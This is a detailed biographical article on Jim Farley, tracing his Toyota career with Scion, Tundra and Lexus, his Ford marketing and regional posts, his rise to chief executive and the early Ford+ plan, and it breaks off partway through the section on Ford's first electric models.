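# Jim Farley: from Toyota and Lexus marketing to chief executive of Ford

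## Education and the Toyota years, 1990 to 2007

James D. "Jim" Farley Jr. (born 1962) is an American car executive who has been president and chief executive of the Ford Motor Company since 1 October 2020. Before Ford he spent 17 years at Toyota, where he ran the launch of Scion, a brand for young buyers, then headed Toyota's marketing in the United States, and ran Lexus, its luxury division, in the US for just under six months. He moved to Ford in November 2007 as head of marketing.

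### Family and education

Farley was born in Buenos Aires, where his father was working as a banker, but his parents had met in Grosse Pointe, Michigan, on the edge of Detroit. The family soon moved to Connecticut and went back to northern Michigan every summer, according to the Automotive Hall of Fame's *James D. “Jim” Farley, Jr*. His grandfather Emmet Tracy was Ford employee number 389, and Farley keeps the badge on his desk, he told graduates in *Jim Farley’s Commencement Address Georgetown University* (Farley, 2026). *Want It Fast and Painless* (Finlay, 2004) described Farley as the grandson of a Grosse Pointe dealer who sold Lincolns and Mercurys, both Ford brands.

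Farley earned his first degree from Georgetown University in Washington in 1985. According to Georgetown University's *How Georgetown Helped Ford CEO Jim Farley Develop a Love for Problem Solving*, he switched from government to economics, and after his first year he worked 20 to 40 hours a week while studying, for a time on Capitol Hill. Ford's *Biography* of him lists the degree as economics and computer science. He then completed an MBA with a focus in finance at UCLA's Anderson School of Management in 1990. He spent the summer between his two years there working in mergers and acquisitions at a finance firm. His father was proud, but Farley hated the work. "I'm not a banker, and I am bored out of my mind," he told the Georgetown graduates in describing the problem.

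Farley took a job at Toyota Motor Sales, the carmaker's American sales company. He told Finlay that when he called home with the news, there was "a long pause on the other end of the line". He answered "Not well" when CBS News asked him years later how his family had taken it.

### First jobs at Toyota

Toyota's press releases date his hiring to 1990, but Farley told the Detroit News it was in the "late '80s" (Noble 2026, *Q&A*). The 1990 date is safer because it matches the year of his MBA and Toyota wrote the releases while he still worked there.

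Lexus cars went on sale in the United States in 1989, before Farley joined Toyota in 1990, so the Automotive Hall of Fame is wrong to state that Toyota hired him to launch the brand. Farley made a similar claim when he told the Georgetown graduates that his job was to "help start" it. He began in the strategic-planning department, then became a Lexus product planner, helping to decide what the division should build next.

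*Toyota Promotes Jim Farley to Group Vice President* (2006), a Toyota press release published by The Auto Channel, lists the posts that followed. Farley managed product planning for trucks, then truck marketing, and was national advertising manager. In Europe, he was Toyota's general manager of product management. He then returned to the American field organisation to run the Central sales area for Lexus. By his late thirties he had worked in product planning, advertising and dealer sales, all of which he would need at Scion.

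Farley's planning work also took him to NUMMI, a West Coast factory that Toyota shared with General Motors. Toyota expected its planners, including Westerners, to spend time in the plants, and at NUMMI he took part in his first gemba. The word means "the real place", and Toyota uses it for the practice of managers going to the production line to help workers solve problems. Farley told Noble that he watched very senior people from Japan walk to the line, find a fault, go to the operator who was struggling with it and try to solve it with the team. He stressed what managers do once they are there: "Going to the line is not the important part." He has since modeled his plant visits as Ford's chief executive on this practice.

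### Scion

At the turn of the century, Toyota was struggling to attract young buyers. The Associated Press reported in August 2003 that the typical buyer of a new Toyota was 47, a year older than the industry average and well above the age of Honda or Nissan buyers. The next generation of buyers was Generation Y, which the agency defined as Americans born between 1977 and 1994, about 71 million people. Toyota had already tried to win younger buyers under its own badge with a programme called Project Genesis, which it gave up in 2001. Part of the difficulty was that young people in Toyota's market surveys called the brand "mainstream", and Farley pointed out that they did not buy mainstream brands of clothes and drinks. Toyota therefore chose a separate name to reach them.

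Much of the plan for Scion existed before Farley joined. When Toyota announced the brand in March 2002, it expected to build about 100,000 cars a year for the first three models, according to Just Auto's *USA Toyota Motor Sales introduces youth oriented Scion marque*. The Auto Channel (2002) reported that month that each car would come in a single specification and that the launch would be in June 2003. Farley arrived in the summer of 2002 in the new post of corporate manager, reporting to Jim Lentz, the vice president of Scion, according to a June report in The Auto Channel (2002). By the Los Angeles motor show in January 2003, he had succeeded Lentz, and Just Auto was quoting him as vice president.

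Toyota (2016) called Lentz the "founding vice president" of Scion, though people sometimes credit Farley with founding the brand. In 2007 Toyota credited both men with the launch. In April it described Farley as responsible for it, and in November a Toyota biography carried by The Auto Channel (2007) used much the same words about Lentz. The dates suggest that it is reasonable to split the credit, since Lentz had the concept and the timetable in place, and Farley ran the brand when the cars, dealers and customers arrived.

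#### How it worked

Toyota sold each Scion model in one specification, which it called "mono-spec". Most carmakers sold a model in several grades and bundled the extras into packages. The Auto Channel (2003) reported at the launch that Scion buyers chose only the model, transmission, colour and any accessories. The first two cars were the xA, a small five-door, and the boxy xB. They cost $12,480 and $13,680 with a manual gearbox, including air conditioning and a six-speaker stereo.

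Under Pure Price, each dealer chose what to charge for a car but could not haggle. Farley told Finlay that the price "has to be the same for all". The advertised price was the price on the contract, and Toyota wanted the same principle to cover accessories, finance and insurance, according to The Auto Channel (2004). General Motors had already been selling its Saturn cars without haggling since the early 1990s. The policy suited young buyers, whom Farley described as "incredibly suspicious" of car dealers and in a hurry to leave.

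Dealers had little room for profit on cheap cars sold at fixed prices, and accessories were meant to provide it. Just Auto counted about 40 accessories for each car, from a $49 shift knob to a $665 set of alloy wheels. WardsAuto reported that Toyota and its dealers expected to sell $1,000 to $3,000 worth with every vehicle. By mid-2004 the average was $1,200, and Farley hoped the third model, the tC coupe, would raise it to $1,500.

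Scion had no showrooms of its own, so a Toyota dealer who wanted the brand signed a "covenant" to follow Scion's prescribed way of doing business and spent $150,000 on staff training and construction. The money paid for a 400-square-foot area inside the Toyota dealership, with plasma screens, internet kiosks and a display of accessories. About two thirds of Toyota's dealers had signed by mid-2004. Farley said that some had told him flatly they did not want to, and that he had never expected all of them to sign.

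Outsiders noticed Scion's promotion most. According to the Associated Press, Scion spent only a tenth of its media budget on television. It also paid for posters in the style of concert bills, films on the sides of buildings, break-dance tours and graffiti exhibitions. "We do 50 nightclub events a month," Farley told Finlay. Before the launch, he told WardsAuto that he was "counting on" members of ethnic minorities to make up most of the buyers.

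A reviewer in the Los Angeles Times' *Thinking inside the box* found something sinister in a huge corporation using underground music to sell its products. A WardsAuto columnist saw a dozen reasons to call the project "dumb, extravagant and unnecessary" and one reason to expect success, which was Toyota's backing. When WardsAuto asked Farley whether Scion would be profitable, he replied, "Define 'profitable.'" He said the brand would earn back Toyota's initial investment but did not disclose the amount.

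#### The sales record

Scion launched in California in June 2003, expanded to the Southeast in February 2004 and reached the rest of the country that June. It delivered 33,000 cars in its first twelve months. Finlay reported that 80 per cent of the buyers were new to Toyota, half were under 35 and 65 per cent were men, whereas women usually made up 65 per cent of buyers in that class of small car. At the time, Farley hoped to sell 75,000 cars in 2004 and 100,000 in 2005. Toyota published the actual sales figures when it closed the brand.

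| Year | Scion sales | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 10,898 | California only, from June |
| 2004 | 99,259 | Farley hoped for 75,000 |
| 2005 | 156,485 | Farley hoped for 100,000; he left Scion that spring |
| 2006 | 173,034 | Peak |
| 2007 | 130,181 | Second-generation xB arrives |
| 2009 | 57,961 | Recession |
| 2010 | 45,678 | Lowest full year |
| 2015 | 56,167 | Last full year before the closure |

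Scion's sales beat Farley's hopes by 32 per cent in the first year and 56 per cent in the second. The 100,000 he had hoped for in 2005 was also Toyota's long-standing target, so Scion beat the company's plan as well. The tC coupe accounted for most of the sales above that target. Farley had expected it to make up 40 per cent of sales, and in 2005 it made up 48 per cent. Toyota had developed the tC faster than any car in its history, from a clay model to showrooms in about a year, and Farley called it the car of his life.

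Scion's sales fell as steeply as they had risen. By 2015 they were 68 per cent below the peak, and in February 2016 Toyota announced that it would fold the remaining models into its main range. Toyota argued that Scion had done its job. Over thirteen years the brand had sold nearly 1.1 million cars, with 70 per cent of buyers new to Toyota and half under 35. The company called Scion a "laboratory" whose lessons, including Pure Price and online buying, the rest of Toyota could now use. It also argued that young people had become more practical and had come to like Toyotas. Its list of executives who had trained at Scion and risen did not include Farley, who was by then at Ford.

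Critics had made the opposite case before the closure. In *Scion and MINI*, published in Fortune, Taylor (2014) argued that Scion had blurred its identity by trying to broaden its appeal, and had then let its cars become dated. The brand had promised quick design changes, yet two of its hatchbacks ran for seven years. It had no small SUV when Americans were rushing to buy them. Taylor's worst example was the second xB, which was larger and less stylish than the first and used more fuel. He grouped Scion with failed brands, going back to Ford's Edsel, that began from marketing and had no engineering advantage.

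Sales figures support Taylor's claim about the xB, though the decline was less dramatic than he suggested. Sales fell by a quarter in 2007, held steady in 2008, and collapsed only in 2009, along with the rest of the market. Farley had left Scion four years earlier. Taylor's wider criticism does apply to Farley, because the method that sold the first cars depended on novelty and Farley was its main promoter.

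Toyota's defence of Scion is also incomplete. The company had hoped to turn young Scion buyers into customers for life, but its closing statement gives no figure for how many later bought a Toyota or a Lexus. With 1,004 dealers and a target of 100,000 cars a year, Scion was also large for an experiment. The evidence suggests that it was good at attracting customers new to Toyota, especially in the three years after its launch, but did not sustain that success. Toyota revived the name in November 2026 as "Scion by Toyota", with a very small utility truck due in the second half of 2027 (Toyota, 2026).

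### Toyota marketing and the Tundra

Farley left Scion at the end of March 2005 to become vice president of marketing for the Toyota brand, again succeeding Lentz, according to The Auto Channel's *Toyota Motor Sales USA Announces Organizational Changes in Marketing, Sales, Service* (2005). In August 2006 Toyota promoted him to group vice president, responsible for advertising, incentives, market planning and the internet. The company said he had brought methods from Scion and that the next task was to launch a new Tundra.

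The Tundra was a full-size pickup, the kind of vehicle on which Ford and General Motors made most of their money. Toyota had failed in this market twice. Truck owners scorned its T100 of 1993, and the first Tundra, of 2000, was smaller and weaker than its American rivals. At the launch of the 2007 model, which matched those rivals in size, Farley told reporters, "We have a chip on our shoulder." Toyota wanted to sell 200,000 of the new trucks that year and about 220,000 the next, WardsAuto reported, and had capacity for 300,000 at two American factories.

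His department aimed the campaign at "True Truckers", its name for people who depended on their pickups every day. According to *Toyota Goes Local, Gets Back to Basics to Market the All-New Tundra*, a Toyota release published by The Auto Channel in 2007, they made up just over a quarter of sales, but the company believed other owners followed their opinion. They were also loyal to Detroit carmakers, and Farley thought few of them would ever visit a Toyota dealership. Toyota therefore took the truck to places they already went, such as bass tournaments, as it had done with Scion at nightclubs. It spent half of its general-market budget on five interests: hunting and fishing, country music, NASCAR racing, construction and sport. A tour called "Prove It!" offered test drives in 350 cities, at places such as fishing-tackle shops and builders' merchants.

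In other respects the two launches had little in common. Scion offered few choices and spent little on television, while the Tundra came in dozens of versions and opened with two Super Bowl advertisements, in which the truck performed on a seesaw five storeys high. The Tundra campaign was the largest in Toyota's history. Press reports put its cost at $100 million, but a source told WardsAuto it was twice that. TVWeek's *Toyota’s McCullough Driven to Succeed* (2008) credited the campaign to Kim McCullough, Toyota's manager for marketing communications, and to the agencies Saatchi & Saatchi and Conill.

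Toyota sold 196,555 Tundras in 2007, 57.4 per cent more than the year before, according to *Toyota Reports 2007 And December Sales*. That was less than 2 per cent short of its target of 200,000, in a shrinking market. Sales of Ford's F-Series fell 13.2 per cent to 690,589, still three and a half times the Tundra's, according to Autoblog's *2007 the year in truck sales* (2008). The Tundra finished fifth, behind the GMC Sierra.

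It is hard to tell how much of the gain came from marketing. The truck was far more competitive than the old one, and Toyota discounted it. AutoRacing1's *Toyota will sell 200,000 Tundras this year* (2007), citing Bloomberg, quotes Lentz as saying that the company was "spending the incentives necessary" to reach 200,000 sales. But supply limited sales, because dealers ran short of the popular versions from January to June, according to *Soft market threatens Tundra sales goal; sets 300K target*. Farley was in the job for only about the first ten weeks of the truck's sales.

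Toyota missed its larger goal of 300,000 sales a year by 2010. Levin (2013), in *Toyota is trying for a do-over in trucks*, blamed the housing slump, the financial crisis, and the effort Ford and General Motors put into their own pickups. Toyota struggled to fill the capacity of its new Texas plant. In 2012 it sold nearly 250,000 Tundras and smaller Tacomas combined.

### Six months at Lexus

On 19 April 2007 Toyota made Farley group vice president and general manager of Lexus in the United States, responsible for sales, marketing and customer satisfaction (The Auto Channel, *Toyota Motor Sales, USA Announces Top Management Changes*, 2007). It was his first post as head of a division. The next day he told the Wall Street Journal that he was in the "shut up and listen" phase, but he also described some plans (Chon, *New Lexus Chief to Focus More on Personalization*, 2007). He wanted dealers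 to use what they knew about each customer to tailor their service, an idea he traced to Scion. He planned to build communities of owners around the rarer models, and he thought Lexus was neglecting wealthy Hispanic buyers.

Farley led Lexus for 175 days. On 11 October 2007 he resigned to run marketing and communications at Ford, and Mark Templin, who had succeeded him at Scion, also replaced him at Lexus, according to The Auto Channel's *Toyota Announces New Leadership at Lexus, Scion* (2007).

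Lexus sold 329,177 vehicles in 2007, up 2.1 per cent, and was again the country's best-selling luxury brand, according to *Lexus Sales Projections for 2008* (Kevin, 2008), published on a site for Lexus enthusiasts. Farley can have had little to do with this, because Lexus already led the luxury market when he arrived and he was there for less than half of the year. The new models of the period, including a hybrid saloon priced above $100,000 and a line of performance cars, were under way before his appointment. He can fairly claim to have kept a healthy business running and to have set out a direction for its customer service, but six months was too short to show whether that direction was right.

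Toyota lost other senior people that autumn. The Los Angeles Times' *Toyota appoints U.S. sales president* reported that Jim Press, a top executive of Toyota's American business, had left and that Deborah Wahl Meyer, the head of marketing at Lexus, had gone to Chrysler. Lentz praised Farley's work and said Toyota had "an amazingly deep bench".

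## Marketing chief and regional head at Ford, 2007 to 2020

### The move from Toyota

Farley left Toyota for Ford in 2007. Ford had finished second in American sales every year since 1931, but Toyota outsold it in the first nine months of 2007. Ford's market share had fallen from 25.7 per cent in 1995 to 16 per cent, and in 2006 it had lost a record $12.6 billion, according to Koenig and Ohnsman's *Ford Names Toyota's Jim Farley to Top Marketing Post* (2007).

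Alan Mulally, who came from Boeing in September 2006 to run Ford, soon decided that its marketing was broken. Ford had gone through five strategies for its cars in five years because nobody could agree on what the brand stood for, according to a magazine profile of Farley, *Ford: A Toyota Vet to the Rescue* (2008). Mulally wanted an outsider who "would break some molds". He also admired Toyota and had studied its manufacturing system while at Boeing, WardsAuto reported.

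A relative of Bill Ford, the company's chairman, had been urging him to hire Farley. When the two men met, Farley talked about his grandfather's ties to Ford. Mulally then offered him authority over worldwide marketing and a large say in which vehicles Ford sold. Farley took two weeks to decide. He had just started at Lexus, he and his wife had adopted a baby girl, and he worried that Mulally's changes might not last. He said he wanted to do "something important", and that adding to Toyota's profits "isn't much of a legacy". Ford also tended to pay better, according to the profile. Toyota had never asked him to sign a non-compete agreement.

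As group vice president of marketing and communications, Farley reported to Mulally. His responsibilities included advertising, public relations, research, brand development and product planning, according to Ford's announcement, which Autoblog reprinted. Product planning mattered most to Mulally, who wanted Farley to "bring the voice of the customer in" while engineers were still designing the cars. Hans-Olov Olsson, a former head of Volvo, had been Ford's chief marketing officer from October 2005 until he retired at the start of 2007, and the post had been empty since. Mulally nevertheless told the Detroit News that Ford had never had a corporate head of marketing, in a report that survives as Autotalk's *Ford lures Toyota VP to bolster marketing*.

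Analysts admired Farley but doubted that he could repeat his success at Toyota. George Peterson of the consultancy AutoPacific warned that he would find Ford's budgets "dramatically different". Ford had less money for advertising and more models to advertise, and it tended to launch a vehicle well and then move the money to the next one. People familiar with the search told The Detroit News that Mulally had wanted someone who might one day be chief executive. Peterson thought Farley could do that job "with a little bit of maturing".

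### Drive One

Farley's first big campaign was meant to close the gap between the quality of Ford's cars and their reputation. Ford launched "Drive One" on 8 April 2008 during *American Idol* and hoped to reach 70 million Americans that week, according to a copy of its launch release. The advertisements had four themes, which Ford called quality, green, safe and smart. They showed Ford employees talking about their work without a script. domain-b's *With employees as brand ambassadors, Ford set to re-claim its title* (2008) quoted a Ford manager who thought employees would have the most credibility with buyers.

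The main evidence was a survey by the research firm RDA Group. Ford owners reported 1,284 faults per 1,000 vehicles, against 1,250 for Toyota and Honda. Ford called the results "statistically equivalent" in WardsAuto's *New Ford Survey to Help Close Quality Perception Gap*. An earlier campaign, "Bold Moves", had also shown employees on screen, but it told the emotional story of Ford's comeback. A Ford spokesman said in MediaPost's *Ford Puts Employees To Work Selling Ford* that Drive One was supposed to give people proof.

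Ford also lent cars for a week to people who drove other makes, then let them pass the car to a friend. Farley wanted to get "one human being talking to another human being about Ford". Autoblog's *Ford's Drive One campaign moving full speed ahead* reports that one borrower, who owned a Volkswagen Beetle, said she was impressed and would never have considered a Ford before. Her response was encouraging, but Ford could not realistically lend a car to everyone who overlooked the brand. Ford had also paid for Autoblog's trip.

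Farley pointed out that Ford had tried six marketing strategies in six years, and asked people to judge this one after five years, not five weeks. But he told dealers that he wanted to sell 100,000 of the Flex, a new family vehicle, in its first year, WardsAuto reported. The Flex arrived just as the recession began, and in 2010 Peterson was still citing it as a launch that Ford had failed to support.

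### The rescue Ford refused

By 2010 Ford was recovering quickly. Its American sales rose 17 per cent in the first eight months of the year, twice the industry's rate, and it earned $4.7 billion in the first half. The trade magazine Ad Age named it Marketer of the Year.

Much of that goodwill came from Ford's decision not to take emergency loans from the American government in 2008, which was not Farley's doing. General Motors and Chrysler took such loans, but Ford, which lost $14.6 billion that year, could refuse because it had arranged large commercial loans in 2006, before Farley arrived. In a Rasmussen Reports poll in October 2010, 55 per cent of people said they were more likely to buy a Ford because it had turned the money down. Farley put the value of the refusal at "more than $1 billion of coverage and customer interest". Ford spent $530 million on American advertising in the first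 half of 2010, so by his estimate the refusal was worth about a year of advertising.

A poll of intentions does not show how many people bought a Ford for this reason, and Farley's billion was a guess. His campaigns do not deserve most of the credit for the recovery, because the cars were also improving and Mulally had already cut the company back to its main brand. Farley made Ford's marketing consistent. He combined advertising with public relations and pushed the company to talk about its current cars instead of Henry Ford. Peter DeLorenzo, a former advertising executive who writes about the industry, told Ad Age that Farley had done "a superb job" and had come "at the perfect time".

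### The Fiesta Movement

The Fiesta was a small car that Ford had sold in Europe since 1976 and planned to bring back to the United States in 2010. Early in 2009, Farley asked his staff what they would do if he could get them 100 to 200 of the European cars. Connie Fontaine's marketing team first thought of a national test-drive tour, but worried about the cost. With the agency Team Detroit, they decided instead to lend the cars, which Farley supplied, to people who would publicise them online, according to O'Loughlin's *Hot Wheels* (2010).

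Applicants had to make their case in a YouTube video. Ford looked for people with an online following and a talent for telling stories, and chose 100 "agents" from more than 4,000 applicants. It gave each of them a Fiesta for six months, with fuel and insurance. In return, they carried out a monthly mission on a theme such as travel, technology or social activism and posted the results, which Ford did not edit. One agent delivered meals to people in need, and another bought one of everything on a restaurant's menu and gave it away in the street. A separate tour eventually offered test drives.

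In WardsAuto's *U.S.-Bound Fiesta Creates New Business Model for Ford*, Farley said he had drawn on Scion, above all on the lesson "don't put people in categories". Scion had also taken its cars to young people in places they already liked, but with the Fiesta, the customers made the advertising.

#### Reach and cost

The agents' videos drew 6.5 million views on YouTube. For Twitter, O'Loughlin gives 40 million impressions, but Ford's *The Best of Fiesta Movement* gives 3.4 million at the end of the six months, and Team Detroit's award entry for Cannes Lions (2010) gives 4 million. The lower figures are more likely to be correct, since they are close to each other and come from the people who ran the campaign.

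The Truth About Cars' *Generation Why* (2013) discounted even the YouTube total because it covered some 700 videos, an average of about 9,300 views each. The columnist had a friend whose single video, with a rented Dodge and a minor rapper, had passed 41 million views.

Awareness among likely buyers is a better measure. Team Detroit reported that 58 per cent of small-car shoppers were familiar with the Fiesta before it went on sale, one point above the average for cars already in showrooms. Farley said it would cost more than $50 million to reach that level through traditional media. "We spent almost nothing," he later told a conference, according to Digiday's *Why Ford Credits Social Media in Turnaround*. That was an exaggeration, because Ford had to import, fuel and insure 100 cars and send test-drive teams to some 200 cities. The saving on the whole launch was also smaller than his remark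 suggests, since the Fiesta's brand manager expected its advertising budget to be 10 to 20 per cent below normal, according to *What's Next for Ford's 'Fiesta Movement' Experiment?*.

#### Did it sell cars?

More than 100,000 people told Ford they were interested in buying a Fiesta. In October 2009, when 50,000 had done so, Ford (2009) said that 97 per cent of them did not drive a Ford. Over 10,000 people then reserved a car, and 14 per cent of the reservations became orders. A Ford spokeswoman said the typical rate for a customer programme was 1 or 2 per cent.

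The comparison makes the campaign look more successful than it was. Fourteen per cent of 10,000 is about 1,400 cars, and these customers had already chosen and priced a Fiesta. About 1.4 per cent of everyone who had expressed interest placed an order, which is an ordinary rate. A reservation also cost nothing and came with a free sound system. Some of the others probably bought a Fiesta later without reserving one, so total sales were probably higher, by an unknown amount.

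The Fiesta's share of the American small-car market was 6.5 per cent in 2010, when it was on sale for only part of the year, and 15.7 per cent in 2011. WardsAuto reported that it fell to 10.7 per cent in 2012 as new rivals arrived, especially the Chevrolet Sonic. Ford also blamed a shortage of cars at dealers. Even the early rise had other causes. Showroom traffic increased when the monthly lease price dropped below $200, according to WardsAuto's *Ford Fiesta Invading C-Segment*. In its entry for Cannes Lions (2011), Team Detroit credited 12,000 sales to a conventional mailing to Ford owners and people who had shown interest in the Fiesta.

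Ford ran the campaign again in 2013, and Fiesta sales rose 33 per cent, against a goal of 20 per cent, according to Chief Marketer's *Silver*. That year Ford also updated the car and advertised it on television. The Fiesta Movement made an unknown car familiar at low cost, but there is little evidence that it sold many cars. Farley nevertheless told Edmunds, in *Jim Farley*, that the Fiesta was "probably the most important car for me", because it was good to drive and almost anyone could afford it.

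### Lincoln and the remark about location data

In September 2009 Farley took charge of Ford's operations in Canada, Mexico and South America in addition to marketing. In August 2010 he became, according to Ford, the first person to lead its marketing, sales and service worldwide. He was already interested in selling software to drivers, and told Ad Age that Sync, Ford's system for phone calls and music, would become "a revenue platform" within ten years. He returned to that idea in his Ford+ plan.

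In 2012 Farley also took over Lincoln, Ford's luxury brand, which he had competed against at Lexus. Lincoln had sold 120,476 vehicles in 2006, just over a third of Lexus's total. Peterson said in 2010 that Ford "threw a lot of money around" on Lincoln launches without making much impression. The Truth About Cars called a Lincoln advertisement with the comedian Jimmy Fallon "idiotic". Lincoln entered China in 2014, while Farley was still head of global marketing.

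On 8 January 2014, during a panel on privacy at the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas, Farley said of Ford's customers, "We know everyone who breaks the law, we know when you're doing it." He said Ford had GPS in their cars but did not pass the data to anyone. He took the remark back the next day, telling CNBC, "We do not track them," and saying he had been answering a hypothetical question, according to LeBeau's *Ford exec backpedals after saying it tracks drivers* (2014).

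His retraction was also too broad. He told CNBC that Ford did not collect such data from its cars, but a Ford spokesperson said only that no data left the car without the customer's consent. Fox Business' *Ford Reverses Claim That it Knows When Customers Break the Law* reported that some services customers could switch on might track them. That same week, the US Government Accountability Office found that major carmakers were keeping location data from navigation systems. It had studied Ford and five others but did not identify each company's policy, according to The Truth About Cars (2014).

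### Europe, 2015 to 2017

At the start of 2015 Farley became head of Ford in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, his first job with responsibility for factories on a large scale. The European business had 52,000 employees and had lost $3.1 billion between 2011 and 2014, according to DSF.my's *Ford went forward while GM retracted* (2017).

Just Auto's *Record breaking Ford returns to profit in Europe* reported that Ford's European business made a pre-tax profit of $259 million in 2015, $857 million better than in 2014, which implies a loss of $598 million that year. In 2016 it earned a record $1.2 billion, with an operating margin of 4.2 per cent. Farley had begun 2016 with a target of $600 million, which the business passed by June.

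In Gardner Web's *Ford Says Its Profits in Europe Will Nearly Quadruple This Year*, he attributed the result to closing three plants, cutting the hourly workforce and offering early retirement to about 10,000 salaried staff. Most of the hard decisions were made before he arrived. DSF.my credits the restructuring plan to Mulally, who retired in 2014. DeLorenzo, by then a fierce critic of Farley, argued in *Ford's Highway to Hell* (2020) that Farley's predecessor in Europe, Steve Odell, had closed the plants and laid off the workers, and that the whole market then recovered.

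DeLorenzo is right about the closures, but he gives little weight to what Farley did next. The early-retirement offers came in 2016, when Farley was in charge, and he sold more SUVs and expensive versions of existing models. Ford (2017) reported that its share of its 50 European markets stayed at 7.7 per cent in 2016, so the record profit owed more to lower costs and more expensive cars than to winning customers from rivals. Ford expected a lower profit in 2017 because of the weak pound and the cost of launching new models, and by 2018, after Farley had left, the European business was losing money again.

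### The succession

In May 2017 Ford replaced its chief executive, Mark Fields, with Jim Hackett, who had run the furniture maker Steelcase. Farley returned to Michigan as president of global markets. He and Joe Hinrichs, who ran global operations, were now the two most senior executives under Hackett. DeLorenzo wrote that Bill Ford had once told him the pair "represented the future of the company".

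Farley worked with Hackett on a plan to restructure Ford and move it away from ordinary cars. In the United States, Ford chose to stop making all of them, including the Fiesta, except the Mustang. Farley also put Ford's advertising account out for review after 73 years with the same agency group. DeLorenzo, whose career was in advertising, called that "flat-out irresponsible".

In April 2019 Hinrichs became president of Ford's automotive business, and Farley took over new businesses, technology and strategy, which covered software, connected vehicles, automation and AI. According to *Ford's President of New Business Reveals Bold New Future Plans*, Farley told the Detroit Free Press that he had once thought electric cars were the most exciting change in the industry, but now thought the data that vehicles share would matter more.

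The new job also kept him out of Ford's worst failure that year, the botched launch of a new Explorer SUV. The Truth About Cars (2020) reported that Ford's profit for 2019 fell by almost 99 per cent and that it lost more than $1.6 billion in the fourth quarter. On 7 February 2020, days after publishing those results, Ford announced that Hinrichs, 53, would retire and that Farley would become chief operating officer on 1 March. Ford's statement, carried in The Auto Channel's *Ford Exec Shakeup* (2020), praised Hinrichs's "highly accomplished 19-year career", but DeLorenzo wrote that the company had forced him out to take the blame.

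DeLorenzo thought Ford had picked the wrong man. He described Farley as belligerent and unable to listen, and claimed that colleagues called him "The Two Jims" because they never knew which one they would meet. He would have preferred Hau Thai-Tang, the head of product development. The column is weak evidence about how Farley treated people, because DeLorenzo named no witnesses and had praised Farley's marketing ten years earlier. He also predicted that the Ford family might have to sell the company within five years, but it was still independent in late 2026.

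On 4 August 2020 Ford announced that Hackett would retire and that Farley would succeed him on 1 October. According to Ford (2020), Bill Ford said that Farley combined "an innate feel for cars and customers" with good instincts for new technology, and that he had seen Farley develop into "a transformational leader". David Whiston, an analyst at Morningstar, had expected the choice since February. According to The Nation Thailand's *Ford CEO Jim Hackett stepping down* (2020), he did not expect Farley to change the plans much and thought the main difference between Farley and Hackett was how they communicated.

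Farley took over a company in poor shape. Its shares had fallen by about 40 per cent under Hackett, to less than $7. The pandemic had closed its factories for weeks, and second-quarter revenue was half that of a year earlier. But Hackett left him the electric Mustang Mach-E SUV, a new F-150 pickup and a revived Bronco, all close to launch. When Farley listed Ford's competitors for reporters, he put Amazon, Baidu, Tesla and Apple ahead of Toyota, according to Aspan's *Ford replaces CEO Jim Hackett with COO Jim Farley* (2020). His financial goal was more traditional. Michigan Public's *Ford Motor Company gets new CEO on October 1st* (2020) reported that he was aiming for an operating margin of 10 per cent.

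## The Ford+ plan and the division of the company, 2020 to 2024

Farley began as chief executive on 1 October 2020 with an online meeting for Ford's global staff. He told them he would improve quality, cut costs and move faster to fix the businesses that were doing badly, according to Ford's announcement, which Automotive World carried. Just Auto reported that he also expected Ford to grow by putting more money and people into its strongest vehicles, selling software to commercial customers, and building electric versions of the Transit van, the F-Series pickup and the Mustang. He said in the Star Tribune's *New CEO's plan for Ford* (2020) that Ford would "compete like a challenger".

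Investors had criticised Hackett for moving slowly, and Farley promised urgency. Ford was already in the middle of an $11 billion restructuring, and Farley had already promised a faster return to strong profits when he became chief operating officer in February, according to Reuters' *Ford's new CEO Farley shakes up management amid promises of urgency* (2020). Adjusted EBIT, Ford's measure of operating profit before items it treats as one-off, had slipped from $7.0 billion in 2018 to $6.4 billion in 2019. In 2020, with the pandemic, it fell to $2.8 billion, Ford reported.

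### Earning money after the sale

Farley presented Ford+ to investors on 26 May 2021. He admitted that before talking about growth, "we first had to earn your confidence back", according to GuruFocus' *Ford Motor Co Capital Markets Day Transcript* (2021).

The main idea was that Ford should keep earning money from a vehicle for as long as someone drove it. Hau Thai-Tang, who ran product development and operations, explained this "always-on" relationship, as Ford called it, to investors that August in FactSet's *J.P. Morgan Automotive Conference* (2021). He said Ford's engineers had learned to think of the first day of production as the end of their work, but it was now the beginning. Modems in the vehicles would send data to Ford, which would send back new software.

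Subscriptions were the most obvious source of income. Ford was about to launch BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some roads. Buyers had already paid for the hardware, and Ford would charge them $600 to switch the system on. After three years they would need a $300 subscription to keep its maps up to date.

Thai-Tang also expected the data to save money. Ford usually learned of a fault from dealers' repair claims, by which time hundreds of thousands of vehicles might have it. With connected vehicles, Ford could find the fault after it had appeared in tens or hundreds of them, and sometimes repair it with a software update. He said this had already saved $50 million on the F-150 and the Mustang Mach-E that year. He also hoped that better service would make customers more loyal, and that Ford could use the data to sell them a more suitable vehicle next time.

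In the slides for its *Capital Markets Day* (2021), Ford calculated profit from services as the number of connected vehicles, times the share of owners who bought a service, times the revenue from each, times the margin. Ford expected to have 33 million connected vehicles by 2028 and thought it could reach a market of $20 billion a year by 2030, or about $600 a year per vehicle. BlueCruise, one of Ford's most advanced products, brought in $200 a year from each driver who bought it over its first three years.

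Commercial customers were a better prospect, because a van in the workshop costs its owner money. Ford already sold 43 per cent of the full-size commercial trucks and vans in the United States. Farley set up Ford Pro to sell these customers vehicles along with charging, repairs, finance and telematics, which tracks where vehicles are and how they are running. Ford expected Ford Pro's revenue to rise from $27 billion in 2019 to $45 billion in 2025.

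Ford also raised its planned spending on electric vehicles to more than $30 billion by 2025. NBC Washington reported that the previous figure was $22 billion. Ford expected 40 per cent of the vehicles it sold worldwide to be fully electric by 2030. It would begin with well-known models, such as the Mustang and the F-150, for which it thought it could charge more. Ford's *Superior Value From EVs, Commercial Business, Connected Services* (2021) set a company-wide target of an 8 per cent adjusted EBIT margin in 2023, a step towards the 10 per cent Farley had named before taking office.

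### The first electric models

The plan at first relied on three electric vehicles, all of which Ford had started work on under Hackett. A small group called Team Edison had developed two of them, the Mustang Mach-E SUV and the F-150 Lightning pickup. Farley deserves some credit for his part in the programme in earlier posts, but it began before he became chief executive.

The Mach-E was already on sale when he presented Ford+, and 70 per cent of its buyers were new to Ford. Ford had unveiled the Lightning a week earlier and had taken 70,000 reservations. The E-Transit van was due on the road by the end of 2021.

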